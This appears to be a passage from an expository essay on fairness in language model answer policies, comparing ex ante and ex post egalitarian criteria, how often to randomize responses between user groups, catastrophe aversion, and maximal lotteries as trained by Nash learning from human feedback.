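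The minimum also fits this scheme because the minimum of (x, x) is x, so expected ex post welfare, as defined earlier for maximin, is one of Fleurbaey's criteria. The table compares it with the square-root version and with ex ante criteria that apply the same functions to expected rewards.

| Criterion | Always A | Coin | Always C | Shared gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
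| Ex ante, square root | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Ex ante, minimum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Ex post, square root | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Ex post, minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Both ex post criteria rank C above the coin, but they rank the shared gamble above C. Their rankings depart from the groups' expected rewards only when the draw creates inequality.

The ranking also depends on how strongly someone dislikes inequality. If φ(u) is u raised to a power k, A's equivalent is 0.5 raised to the power 1/k. This is 0.5 when k is 1, about 0.42 when k is 0.8 and 0.25 when k is 0.5. It falls below 0.4 only when k is less than about 0.76. A mild egalitarian therefore prefers both A and the coin to C, and faces no conflict in the church example.

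Fleurbaey derives the form of his criterion from dominance and two weak versions of Pareto. One applies only when there is no risk, and the other only when everyone is sure to fare equally well. The proof replaces the rewards from each response with equal rewards of e. Each replacement is as good as the original, so by dominance the whole policy is as good as before. Now everyone faces the same risk, so the restricted Pareto principle ranks policies by expected reward, which is the expected value of e. Fleurbaey doesn't assume that society maximizes expected utility, but his conditions imply that it maximizes the expected value of something. (The full proof allows for small gaps, which a continuity condition closes.)

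To defend dominance, he imagines an adviser who shares the decision maker's values and knows the result of the draw. If the decision maker could ask this adviser for a recommendation, she should follow it. When one option is better whatever the result, she can work out the recommendation without asking.

A developer can make a policy's score depend only on the groups' expected rewards in more cases by weighting groups according to their rank within each response. Suppose the worse-off group gets a weight of a and the better-off group gets 1 − a. The score then depends only on expected rewards as long as the groups' ranking never reverses between responses. This is true of a mixture of A and C, since group 2 never does better than group 1, but not of the coin. The coin's score is 1 − a, so C is better when a is above 0.6. The extreme case is *ex-post leximin*, which compares the expected reward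 of whichever group is worst off under each response and uses the next rank to break ties. Unlike maximin, it ranks A above a response worth (0, 0).

### The price of looking at everyone together

Fleurbaey's criterion can let a group that has nothing at stake affect the decision. Suppose group 2 will get 0.4 whatever the developer does, and group 1 will get either 0.4 for certain or a fair gamble between 1 and 0. The gamble raises group 1's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.5, but the ex post rule rejects it because it lowers the expected minimum from 0.4 to 0.2. If group 2 were instead sure of 1, the minimum would always be group 1's payoff, and the rule would accept the same gamble because it would raise the expected minimum from 0.4 to 0.5.

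This is awkward when the unaffected group is large or long dead. Fleurbaey gives the example of people who have died, whose well-being might then affect how the living should handle risk. Leaving them out avoids this, but a policy's ranking can then change merely because time has passed.

Fleurbaey shows that there is no easy repair. Suppose we add a principle that if some people share a gamble equally and everyone else faces no risk and no change, the expected rewards of the people taking the gamble decide. Take three policies, each of which depends on a coin:

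| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone gambles | (4.01, 2) | (0.01, 2) |
| Nobody gambles | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Both gamble together | (2.99, 2.99) | (0.99, 0.99) |

Ann expects 2.01 if she gambles alone and 2 if nobody gambles, so under the new principle, Ann gambling alone is better than nobody gambling. If both people gamble together, each expects 1.99, so nobody gambling is better than both gambling. But an egalitarian who uses square roots prefers both gambling to Ann gambling alone, whether the coin lands heads or tails. By dominance, both gambling is then better than Ann gambling alone, so the ranking is circular. Fleurbaey proves that a society that accepts both dominance and the new principle must maximize a weighted sum of expected rewards. This strengthens Harsanyi's theorem because it assumes less.

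The criterion has nonetheless been easy to extend. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) uses it to choose medical or social treatments when the probabilities may be unknown. The method converts the outcomes in each possible state into an equivalent, then applies whatever rule one would use for a single person facing that uncertainty.

### Fleurbaey's reply to Diamond

The ex post criteria in the table give the coin the same score as always giving A, so they are still open to Diamond's original criticism, as Mongin and Pivato point out.

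Fleurbaey replies much as Broome did. He intends rewards to include everything relevant about how a person ends up, so if a fair draw makes (1, 0) better, the numbers should already reflect it. He thinks a person's reward can include her having had a chance to win, because that is a fact about her, but can't include society's general dislike of inequality. Readers who reject this can restrict the criterion to choices between equally fair procedures. For example, once Ann has won a fair toss, giving her the prize may be just as good as a toss that hasn't happened yet.

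Suppose having a fair chance raises the loser's reward from 0 to f, while the winner still gets 1. With the minimum, the coin is better than C only if f is above 0.4, so the chance alone must be worth more than the compromise. With the square root, f only has to be above about 0.07. Someone moderately averse to inequality could therefore accept Fleurbaey's whole framework and still choose the coin.

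### Deciding as one would with full information

If dominance and Pareto conflict, we need a reason to give up one rather than the other. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) argues against Pareto. In its main example, two children, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind. Teresa, a stranger, can choose one of two medicines to give to both. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8. The second leaves one child with excellent vision, worth 1, and the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. Each child is equally likely to be the one with excellent vision, so each child's expected value is 0.825.

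Their argument runs as follows:

1. If Teresa knew which child would get the severe impairment, she should choose the first medicine, because helping the child who would be worse off matters more than a slightly higher total.
2. Whatever happens, the second medicine will leave one child with the severe impairment.
3. Teresa therefore knows that with full information she would rightly prefer the first medicine, whatever the information turned out to be.
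4. If someone knows that she would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state, she should rank them that way now.
5. Teresa should therefore choose the first medicine.

Ex ante Pareto requires the second medicine, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that it is wrong in this case.

A utilitarian would reject premise 1, because the totals are 1.65 and 1.6. So would someone who decides as if she had an equal chance of being either child. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think this approach treats one person's gains as if they could make up for another's losses. An ex ante egalitarian who accepts premise 1 has to reject premise 4, or argue that the first two premises leave out something that matters.

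Premise 4 seems especially hard to reject when the decision maker creates the randomness. A developer can have the software draw an answer and look at it before sending it. If the software draws A and she thinks C is better, she will send C instead. She will do the same if it draws B. She knows this before the draw, so it is hard to see why she should hold one. Epstein and Segal would answer that she should stick to her plan because the losing group has had its chance, but this answer works only if having had a chance matters.

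Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for that possibility. On the *prophylactic view*, lotteries are fair only because they prevent favoritism. An impartial Teresa then gains nothing from a lottery, and the argument succeeds. On the *distributive view*, a chance is a good that people can share equally, so losing after a fair chance is less unfair than losing without one. Premise 1 then compares two considerable impairments with an unequal result that followed a fair draw, and Teresa might reasonably prefer the latter. They don't say which view is correct. The argument shows that the final distribution can't be ignored, but not that C must be better than the coin.

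They also limit the argument to cases in which the answer would be the same whatever one learned. If only Adam needed treatment, Teresa would want the second medicine if it was going to work and the first if it wasn't. She wouldn't always choose the same medicine with full information, so the principle doesn't apply, and she can still use Pareto to decide. The same is true of the shared gamble between (1, 1) and (0, 0).

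They extend the principle to weaker cases. Suppose a policy gives A or C with equal probability, and the alternative is always to give C. After the draw, an egalitarian developer who chose the policy may wish she had chosen the alternative, but if she chose the alternative, she will never regret it. She should therefore always give C.

### A good gamble for each person

Teresa could try to justify the second medicine to each child separately. She could tell Bill that, thinking only of his interests, she weighed his chance of excellent vision against his risk of a severe impairment, and that a guardian who knew what she knew would have done the same. She could tell Adam the same thing. On this view, nobody can complain about losing a gamble that was good for him.

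Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer by changing what Teresa knows. Suppose the second medicine is certain to help Adam most, and Teresa knows this, but Bill's guardian thinks each child has an equal chance. The guardian would favor the second medicine, but Teresa couldn't justify the choice to Bill by citing that preference. If Teresa doesn't know either but could easily find out, she should, and the guardian's consent doesn't excuse her if she fails to. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that what matters is what a fully informed guardian would want. In the original case, Teresa can't find out which child will lose, but she does know that one of two fully informed guardians would object.

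I think a defender of the gamble can still reply, though the last step makes the position harder to hold. If Teresa knows or could find out that Bill will lose, Bill can complain that she ignored a fact about him. In the original case, she had no such fact to use. The disagreement is then about whether someone who loses a fair gamble can complain on the grounds that somebody was bound to lose, even if nobody could have known who.

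It also isn't obvious whose expectations the Pareto principle refers to. Group 1 and group 2 each expect 0.5 from the coin. But we can instead describe the parents as "the group that wins the draw" and "the group that loses it". The losing group expects 0 from the coin and 0.4 from C. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle's usual definition is incomplete and compares two ways to complete it. On the lenient reading, a policy has to be better for everyone under at least one suitable way of picking people out. This reading is equivalent to a version of utilitarianism. On the stricter reading, which the paper prefers, the policy has to be better for everyone under all suitable ways. If "the losing group" counts as a suitable description, the strict principle doesn't require the coin, and the conflict with dominance disappears.

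Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve question whether respect for autonomy favors the coin, even if the people affected are adults who want it. They doubt that deferring to poorly informed wishes promotes autonomy, and they argue that people's autonomy covers only choices they have a right to make, while the medicine belongs to Teresa. They accept that someone acting as each person's agent may have good reason to take the gamble. A doctor advising one patient is such an agent, but a public official also has to consider how benefits are distributed. A language model looks more like the doctor when it answers one parent, though the developer who sets its policy for every parent looks more like the official.

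### When the choice depends on the timing

Prospects and results can also conflict when someone is uncertain which decision they will face. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied rules that pick one list of rewards, F(S), from a set S of available lists. The sets are convex, so they include the results of lotteries. They are also *comprehensive*, meaning that if a list of rewards is available, so is any list with lower rewards.

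Suppose decision S will arise with probability λ and decision T otherwise. If the planner waits to see which one arises, the groups' expected rewards are λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T). If she makes a plan for both in advance, she chooses from the set of averages λS + (1 − λ)T. Myerson proved two theorems:

- *Theorem 1*: If a rule is Pareto optimal and linear, it is utilitarian. Linear means that F(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T), so planning early and waiting give the same expected rewards.
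- *Theorem 2*: If a rule is Pareto optimal, concave and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it is either utilitarian or egalitarian. Concave means that F(λS + (1 − λ)T) ≥ λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T) for every group, so planning early never lowers anyone's expected reward.

A utilitarian rule here maximizes a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with fixed weights. An egalitarian rule equalizes the groups' rewards, measured in fixed units, at the highest level available. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing options the rule didn't choose doesn't change its choice.

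For an example, suppose a parent is equally likely to ask about church or about school. For each question, the model can give a compromise or a one-sided answer:

| Question | One-sided answer | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Church | (1, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| School | (0.2, 1) | (0.4, 0.4) |

A maximin developer who waits for the question chooses the compromise each time, since no lottery can give the worse-off group more than 0.4. Both groups then expect 0.4. If she plans before the question arrives, she chooses both one-sided answers, and both groups expect 0.6. A utilitarian with equal weights chooses the one-sided answers at either time. A maximin developer who decides whether to take the minimum before or after averaging over prompts is therefore also deciding when to evaluate fairness.

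Under other rules, a group can prefer that the planner wait. Suppose a rule maximizes the product of the two groups' rewards. On one question, any lottery over A and B is available, and the rule selects (0.5, 0.5). On a second, equally likely question, the best available rewards are (1, 0.2), so the rule selects those. If the planner waits, the groups expect 0.75 and 0.35. If she plans early, the product of expected rewards is highest at 0.55 each, so group 1 loses 0.2. Myerson's egalitarian rule avoids this only by requiring equal rewards, which means holding group 1 down to 0.2 on the second question if the planner waits.

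Linearity doesn't rule out all concern for equality. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) showed that with two people, the linear and weakly Pareto optimal rules are exactly the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way. In the church example, all lotteries over A and B have the same sum of expected utilities, so a tie-break in favor of equality selects the fair coin. A utilitarian can therefore make Diamond's choice, but only because the groups gain equally from their favorite answers.

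Related work on bargaining has led to *relative utilitarianism*, which measures each person's gain as a share of the most that person could gain and adds up the shares. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) finds that this solution is efficient ex ante when people face a lottery over future bargaining problems, while two well-known alternatives are not. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2023) derives it from a few standard axioms and the requirement that randomizing over actions make nobody better or worse off. Relative utilitarianism doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's rewards, but it doesn't account for how much each group cares about the answer.

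### Giving weight to both views

Someone who finds both kinds of equality important could put a weight of d on ex ante welfare and 1 − d on expected ex post welfare:

$$W_d(p) = d\,\min_g \sum_y p(y)\,r_g(y) + (1-d)\sum_y p(y)\,\min_g r_g(y)$$

The coin scores 0.5d, because its expected minimum is 0, and C scores 0.4 whatever d is, so the coin is better only if d is above 0.8. For a compromise worth c to each group, the cutoff is 2c, so a compromise worth 0.1 loses to the coin when d is above 0.2. Using square-root equivalents instead of the minimum lowers the cutoff for C from 0.8 to 0.6, because the coin's outcomes then score above 0.

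When both views are weighted, a policy that gives C with probability q and otherwise flips the coin scores qc + (1 − q)d/2. This is linear in q, so apart from ties the best policy always uses C or never does. Kim and colleagues' balanced objective instead moves between the two views by changing the functions inside and outside the expectation.

Economists have developed more general versions. Mongin and Pivato describe a 1997 proposal by Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler that assigns weights to every combination of person and outcome. It uses several such sets of weights, calculates a policy's weighted average under each and takes the lowest. In Mongin and Pivato's example, there are four sets of weights:

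| Set | Group 1 under A | Group 1 under B | Group 2 under A | Group 2 under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Here the columns refer to the side of the coin that would lead to A or B. The coin's lowest average is 0.4, while always giving A has a lowest average of 0.3, so the coin still ranks higher, as Diamond prefers. Equal results rank higher still, since a certain 0.5 for each group scores 0.5. With these weights, C scores 0.4 and ties with the coin. The simple formula for W_d belongs to the same family, but the theory does little to determine which weights to use.

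Gajdos and Maurin (2004), whom Mongin and Pivato also discuss, allow other ways of measuring inequality and uncertainty. Their formula is a weighted average of two terms, one dealing with uncertainty first and the other with inequality first. They also weaken the Pareto principle, so that unanimity counts only if people agree both before and after the draw. Parents agree on the coin before the draw, but afterward one group would rather have had C, so the weakened principle doesn't settle the choice. In 2013, the economist Kota Saito derived a similar weighted sum from axioms about individual choice, with one parameter for how much a person cares about equal opportunity relative to equal outcomes.

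Fleurbaey objects that combining the two criteria adds up their drawbacks, as the church example shows. If c is below d/2, the combined rule picks the coin even though C is better than either result, which violates dominance. If c is between d/2 and 0.5, it picks C even though both groups expect more from the coin, which violates ex ante Pareto. Both kinds of compromise exist for every d strictly between 0 and 1, so changing d only changes which principle the rule violates more often.

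The combined rule also violates independence, and it can lead a developer to change her mind after the coin toss. At d = 0.9, the coin scores 0.45 and C scores 0.4, so she prefers the coin. But if the coin lands on A, A scores 0, and she would want to switch to C unless her rule took the earlier chance into account.

One way to keep dominance is to combine the two kinds of reward for each person before assessing inequality. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, defend such a view for choices that affect who will exist. They argue for an egalitarian distribution of a combination of people's final and expected well-being. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, also seek to include fair prospects in an ex post criterion.

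In the church example, suppose each person's expected reward has a weight of m and their realized reward a weight of 1 − m. After the coin flip, the losing group has 0.5m and the winning group has 1 − 0.5m. With the minimum, the coin is better than C when m is above 0.8, the same cutoff as for d. With the square root, m only has to be above 0.2. This approach respects dominance because the loser's chance is now part of the result. But the value of A then depends on how likely the model was to give B, and a reward model can't compute that probability from the response alone.

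## Drawing once per model, per user or per response

A developer who has decided to choose between A and B with a fair coin still has to decide how often to flip it. She could flip it once and use the result for every user, flip it once for each user, or flip it again for every response. In all three cases, a user has a one-half chance of getting a suitable answer to any question. Each group's expected reward is therefore 0.5, and every ex ante criterion ranks the three options equally.

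Ordinary sampling makes a new random draw for every response. Software could draw once per user by storing one random number per account. A single draw for the whole model can happen by accident, if chance events in training break the tie between A and B and greedy decoding then gives every user the favored option.

### Two hundred users and a coin

Suppose each group has 100 users, and each user asks 100 questions like the one about church. Each question has two answers. One is worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, and the other has the reverse values. A user's score is her average reward over the 100 questions, and a group's score is the average of its members' scores.

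With one draw for the model, one group scores 1 and the other scores 0.

With one draw per user, the number of winners in each group follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Each group's score is therefore about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For two independent, normally distributed numbers with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, the smaller one is on average

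$$\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} = 0.5 - 0.05 \times 0.564 \approx 0.47$$

The losers never get a suitable answer. About half of all users lose, so the worst-off user scores 0.

With one draw per response, each user gets about 50 suitable answers out of 100, again with a standard deviation of 5. A group's score averages 10,000 draws, so its standard deviation is 0.005 and the lower of the two scores is about 0.497. The unluckiest of 200 users is on average about 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, so her score is 0.5 − 2.75 × 0.05, or about 0.36.

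| Policy | Expected score of the worse-off group | Expected score of the worst-off user |
|---|---|---|
| One draw for the model | 0 | 0 |
| One draw per user | 0.47 | 0 |
| One draw per response | 0.497 | 0.36 |
| Always C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Once each user has her own draw, the worse-off group does better under the coin than under the compromise, but the worst-off user still does better under the compromise after 100 questions. Drawing more often helps only if we add up rewards before taking the minimum. If we take the minimum over groups for each response, as expected ex post welfare does, the coin scores 0 however often the developer flips it, because every answer suits only one group.

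### How many questions it takes

By the law of large numbers, each user's share of suitable answers approaches one half as she asks more questions, but slowly, because the typical gap shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The worst-off of 200 users would need about 190 questions before she could expect to do as well as under C. The worst-off user does worse when there are more users. Among a million, her share would be about 0.26 after 100 questions, and she would need about 590 to reach 0.4. A user who asks only four questions has a 1 in 16 chance of never getting a suitable answer.

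Linking the draws can reduce this bad luck. If the software picks A or B at random for a user's first question and then alternates, every answer still has even odds of being A or B, but each user gets exactly 50 suitable answers. The software must then store what it gave each user before.

A system could also draw once per question and reuse the result for everyone, for example by storing its answers. If all 200 users ask the same 100 questions, every member of a group gets the same score, and the lower of the two groups' scores is about 0.46 on average. This is worse for the worse-off group than separate draws, which give it 0.497. But it is better for the worst-off user, who would expect 0.36 with separate draws, because sharing draws removes differences in luck within a group.

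### When rewards do not add up

These calculations assume that a good answer can make up for a bad one, which is reasonable for a preference about style. If a user likes short replies and half of them are long, each long one is a small nuisance, and her overall experience is roughly the average of her experiences with each reply.

Suppose a seriously ill patient asks whether to accept a harsh treatment that might extend her life. One group of patients cares most about living longer and the other about comfort. She will probably make this decision only once, so for this question a draw per response is equivalent to a draw per user. Good answers about recipes won't make up for advice that goes against what she values. The same is true of a tenant who asks whether to sign away a legal claim.

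Mertens and colleagues make a similar distinction. A company that processes many videos a day can judge its system by average delay and power use, while a patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about its result. They also describe harms that depend on a single moment. The risk of injury in a car crash rises faster than the force of the impact, so one severe collision is more dangerous than many light bumps with the same total force.

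Their worked example shows how these timescales can conflict. Three workers of differing skill share three toxic tasks for 30 days. Harm to a worker rises steeply at a dose of about 25 in a day or 400 in a month. If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task and the least skilled does the mildest, their average daily doses are about 17.5, 10 and 8. All three are below the daily threshold, but after a month the most skilled worker has received about 525.

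Mertens and colleagues trained a separate policy for each timescale. The policy trained on daily harm mostly matched workers to tasks by skill. The policy trained on monthly totals rotated the three workers and kept them near the monthly threshold, though it sometimes exceeded the daily threshold. The policy trained on long-run averages protected the two more skilled workers at the expense of the least skilled. A fourth policy, trained on all three timescales at once, gave the least skilled worker even more of the worst task.

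The scoring probably explains much of the sacrifice. The functions add up the workers' scores, and a further dose takes almost nothing off the score of a worker already far above a threshold, so concentrating the harm on one person can raise the total. Using the lowest worker's score instead of the sum would discourage this. But the example shows that a long horizon alone doesn't protect the worst-off person.

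When a user's benefit is not the sum of the rewards from each response, the three ways of drawing no longer all give the same expected benefit. Suppose a user gains from advice only if it is consistent, so that her benefit is the square of her share of suitable answers. Her expected benefit is 0.5 with one draw per user but only about 0.25 with a draw per response. A parent who is told on Monday that church is a household rule and on Tuesday that the teenager can stay home may be in this position. In the extreme case, where a single bad answer removes all the benefit, one draw per user gives her an even chance of avoiding a bad answer, while 100 separate draws give her almost no chance. If her benefit is instead the square root of the share, a draw per response is better, at about 0.71 against 0.5.

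### Losing to chance and losing to the other group

The three ways of drawing also differ in how one user's result relates to another's. With one draw for the model, group 1 wins exactly when group 2 loses, whereas nobody's result depends on anyone else's when there is a draw per user.

Rowe (2019), in *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off at the Expense*, argues that this difference matters morally. Rowe starts with the same values as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's two medicines, but only one child, Ann. A safe treatment would give her partial sight, worth 0.8, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 0.65 or 1. Rowe assumes that if only Ann's interests are at stake, a stranger should choose the risky treatment because its expected value is higher. Adding a second child, Bill, who will have partial sight whatever happens, doesn't change the answer, even though the risky treatment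 now guarantees inequality.

If both children need treatment and their risks are independent, Rowe would give both the risky treatment. One child may do worse than the other, but not because the other did well. A complaint of unfairness arises when the risks are inversely correlated, since one child then ends up better off at the other's expense.

On this view, group 2 can complain about a single draw that gives everyone A, but a user who loses her own separate draw can't complain about those who won. Rowe also considers a harder case, in which both children must get the same treatment. Their risks are still independent, but there is a 50 percent chance that one will turn out to need the safe treatment and the other the risky one. This case is closer to that of a developer who sets one policy for everybody. Rowe generally holds that choosing the option with the higher expected value is permissible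 when risks are independent, however many people are involved.

In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) gives a reason to doubt that independence matters so much. He compares a coin toss to a device that already has the winner's name on it. An impartial observer doesn't care whether the name is Ann or Bob, so it shouldn't matter to her whether she can read it. She knows that one person will win and the other will lose. He calls this a *micro* risk, where the overall distribution is known but who gets which outcome is not. In a *macro* risk, nobody knows whether everyone will do well or everyone will do badly.

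Two hundred independent draws are almost entirely a micro risk, because the developer knows that about 100 users will lose, with a standard deviation of about 7. Applying Fleurbaey's equally-distributed equivalent to the 200 individual scores, using square roots, gives 0.25 for one draw per model, 0.251 for one draw per user, 0.4 for C and about 0.499 for one draw per response.

His criterion therefore treats one draw per model and one draw per user as almost equally bad, although the first fails an entire group and the second fails half of each group. Anyone who finds one draw per model much worse can't justify that by the number of losers alone. They must think that groups matter in their own right, or agree with Rowe that it matters how people come to lose.

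Fleurbaey gives one reason to draw late. Hope and fear affect how well a life goes, so a person's well-being may depend on her prospects as well as on the final result. The later the draw, the longer everyone has the same prospects. This favors a fresh draw for each response over a draw that fixes every response in advance, but only if users know about the draw, which they can't see in ordinary sampling.

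### Whether shared fates are fairer or more catastrophic

A single draw for the model also gives everyone within a group the same outcome. An egalitarian might welcome this equality, but someone who fears catastrophes would object that all 100 members could lose at once.

*Catastrophe avoidance* is a preference for fewer simultaneous losses when the expected number is the same, even if some loss becomes more likely. In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that it conflicts with an equal sharing of risk. Fleurbaey illustrates the conflict with four ways to expose Ann and Bob to a risk of death, each with one expected death:

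| Arrangement | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob dies for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A coin decides who dies | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each has an independent one-half risk | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both live or both die | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Replacing Bob's certain death with independent risks lowers the probability of exactly one death by 0.5 and raises the probabilities of no deaths and two deaths by 0.25 each. Replacing independent risks with a shared fate changes the probabilities by the same amounts. If society maximizes expected utility and its utility depends only on the number of deaths, either both changes are improvements or neither is. Anyone who accepts these assumptions and prefers independent risks to Bob's certain death because they are fairer must therefore prefer the shared fate to both, which is the opposite of catastrophe avoidance.

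Keeney's general result assumed independent risks, and Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) extended it to dependent risks in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. They call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if it has the same mean but is more spread out. If each person's probability of dying is fixed, a higher correlation between two people's risks makes the distribution more catastrophic. For any number of people, the distribution is most catastrophic when their deaths coincide as much as those probabilities allow.

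By this definition, a single draw for the model is as catastrophic as possible for each group, because either none or all of its 100 members lose. But it is the least catastrophic option for the two groups together, because exactly 100 of the 200 users always lose.

Bernard and colleagues also show that equalizing risks doesn't have to make them more catastrophic. Suppose two people have independent risks of death of 1/2 and 1/4, so both die with probability 1/8. A policy could instead give each person a risk of 3/8 and ensure that they never both die. The new risks are more equal and less catastrophic. Tossing a coin between A and B is similar, since it gives the groups equal odds and they never both lose.

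Fleurbaey rejects catastrophe avoidance as a basic principle. Suppose n people can choose between a 1/n chance that they all gain $10 and a certain gain of $10 for one of them. He thinks fairness obviously favors the shared chance. By symmetry, a 1/n risk that they all lose $10 should be better than a certain loss of $10 for one of them, and he sees early death as a larger loss of the same kind.

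He allows two exceptions. First, when losses are very large, people might reasonably set equality aside and try to minimize the number of victims, as in triage. Second, a disaster that kills everyone also prevents all their descendants from existing, so n deaths at once can be more than n times as bad as one. By 2009, Fleurbaey was stressing the second, suggesting that catastrophe avoidance may be attractive only when people worry about whether later generations will exist.

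Some examples favor sharing a risk, while others favor spreading it. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, describe the economist Thomas Schelling's case of a family of four who must fly on some of four planes, one of which is defective. Each person's risk is the same however they divide up, but traveling together nearly eliminates the chance that some will have to mourn the others. The U.S. president and vice president, however, fly separately because losing both would be much more than twice as bad as losing one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with 200 certain deaths, and would prioritize preventing the former. Sunstein's comparison and the president's case both fit Fleurbaey's exception for losses that compound.

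Surveys give little support to catastrophe avoidance. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 favor accepting the more catastrophic option, 3 favor avoiding it and 3 are mixed. In a study of the London Underground, 20 percent of the 222 people surveyed agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought separate accidents were worse. In another study, 52 of 53 people chose to give 100 islanders equal doses of a scarce serum instead of protecting half of them better, although equal doses made the number of deaths more variable.

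The choices were hypothetical, though, and depended heavily on wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72 percent chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 22 percent did when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 lives, and none was about advice.

For a language model, the choice between a single draw and separate draws depends a lot on whether 100 bad answers do more than 100 times the harm of one. Answers in an unwanted style almost certainly don't. Unsuitable advice might if members of a group rely on one another for a second opinion, because when the group loses a single draw for the model, everyone they ask will have had the same advice. Separate draws make this very unlikely, since the chance that fewer than 30 of a group's 100 members win their draws is about 2 in 100,000.

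Separate draws don't protect users from a fault in the model that produces them all. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a car navigation system that makes drivers' accident risks more equal but could also link those risks, if a software bug made the system fail in every car on the same day. The coin's odds can likewise be wrong for every user at once. If training has shifted them from 50–50 to 88–12 in favor of A, fresh draws will give each member of group 2 about 12 suitable answers in 100.

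## Lottery rules based on proportionality or majority comparison

Maximin randomizes to protect the group with the lowest expected reward. Other rules randomize because no response wins every majority vote, because groups should influence answers in proportion to their size, or because no set of users should be able to do better with its own share of the probability. These rules can produce quite different lotteries over the same responses. Several use only people's rankings, so they don't require comparing rewards between groups.

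### Maximal lotteries

Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer response y to response z. The *majority margin* of y over z is

$$M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$$

A *maximal lottery* is a lottery p whose expected margin is never negative, whatever lottery q it faces:

$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed them in 1984. They are based on a game in which two players each name a response, and the first player's score is the majority margin of their response over the other player's. The imaginary opponent chooses a rival response, rather than weights for the groups as in maximin.

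*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) trains a language model to play this game. The developer fits a model that predicts how likely a random annotator is to prefer one response to another, then looks for the policy with the best win rate against its toughest rival. This policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) proved that this policy is a maximal lottery if indifferent annotators choose at random.

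In their example of a majority cycle, three people rank three colors. Ana ranks them red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Let r, b and g be the probabilities of the three colors. Every margin is 1/3, so the lottery ties or beats red only if g ≥ b, blue only if r ≥ g, and green only if b ≥ r. All three probabilities must therefore be 1/3.

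*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) defends the lottery on the grounds that any deterministic choice would arbitrarily favor one of three equal groups. But whichever color the lottery produces, two of the three people prefer the same other color. The guarantee applies to the lottery itself and doesn't ensure that a majority will be content with the result.

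Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on copies of Gemma 2 2B, using 2,048 simulated comparisons between colors. A self-play method from the same family as NLHF produced each color about a third of the time. RLHF produced green every time, because chance variation in training can give one color a slightly higher reward.

In a second test, two people preferred red to green to blue, and three preferred blue to red to green. The self-play model nearly always answered blue, the majority's favorite, and the RLHF model nearly always answered red. The paper counts this against RLHF, but everyone ranked red first or second, while two people ranked blue last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses by their average share of the vote against the alternatives. This *Borda rule* tends to favor compromises.

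Maximal lotteries do have a strong guarantee about total reward. In Halpern and colleagues' setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1, each annotator makes one comparison, and η measures how sharply choices respond to differences in reward. For large η, no method can guarantee more than about 2/η of the best possible total, and NLHF reaches this limit. RLHF without a KL penalty can't guarantee more than about 1/η. These guarantees concern the expected total, so one group can still get nothing.

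### What happens at 51 to 49

In the church example, suppose 51 percent of parents belong to group 1 and 49 percent to group 2. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49. A response that beats every other response is a *Condorcet winner*, and the only maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. Every parent in group 2 therefore always gets a reward of 0. If two percent of parents moved to group 2, the policy would always give B. If the groups were equal, every margin would be zero and every lottery would be maximal, including one that always gives A.

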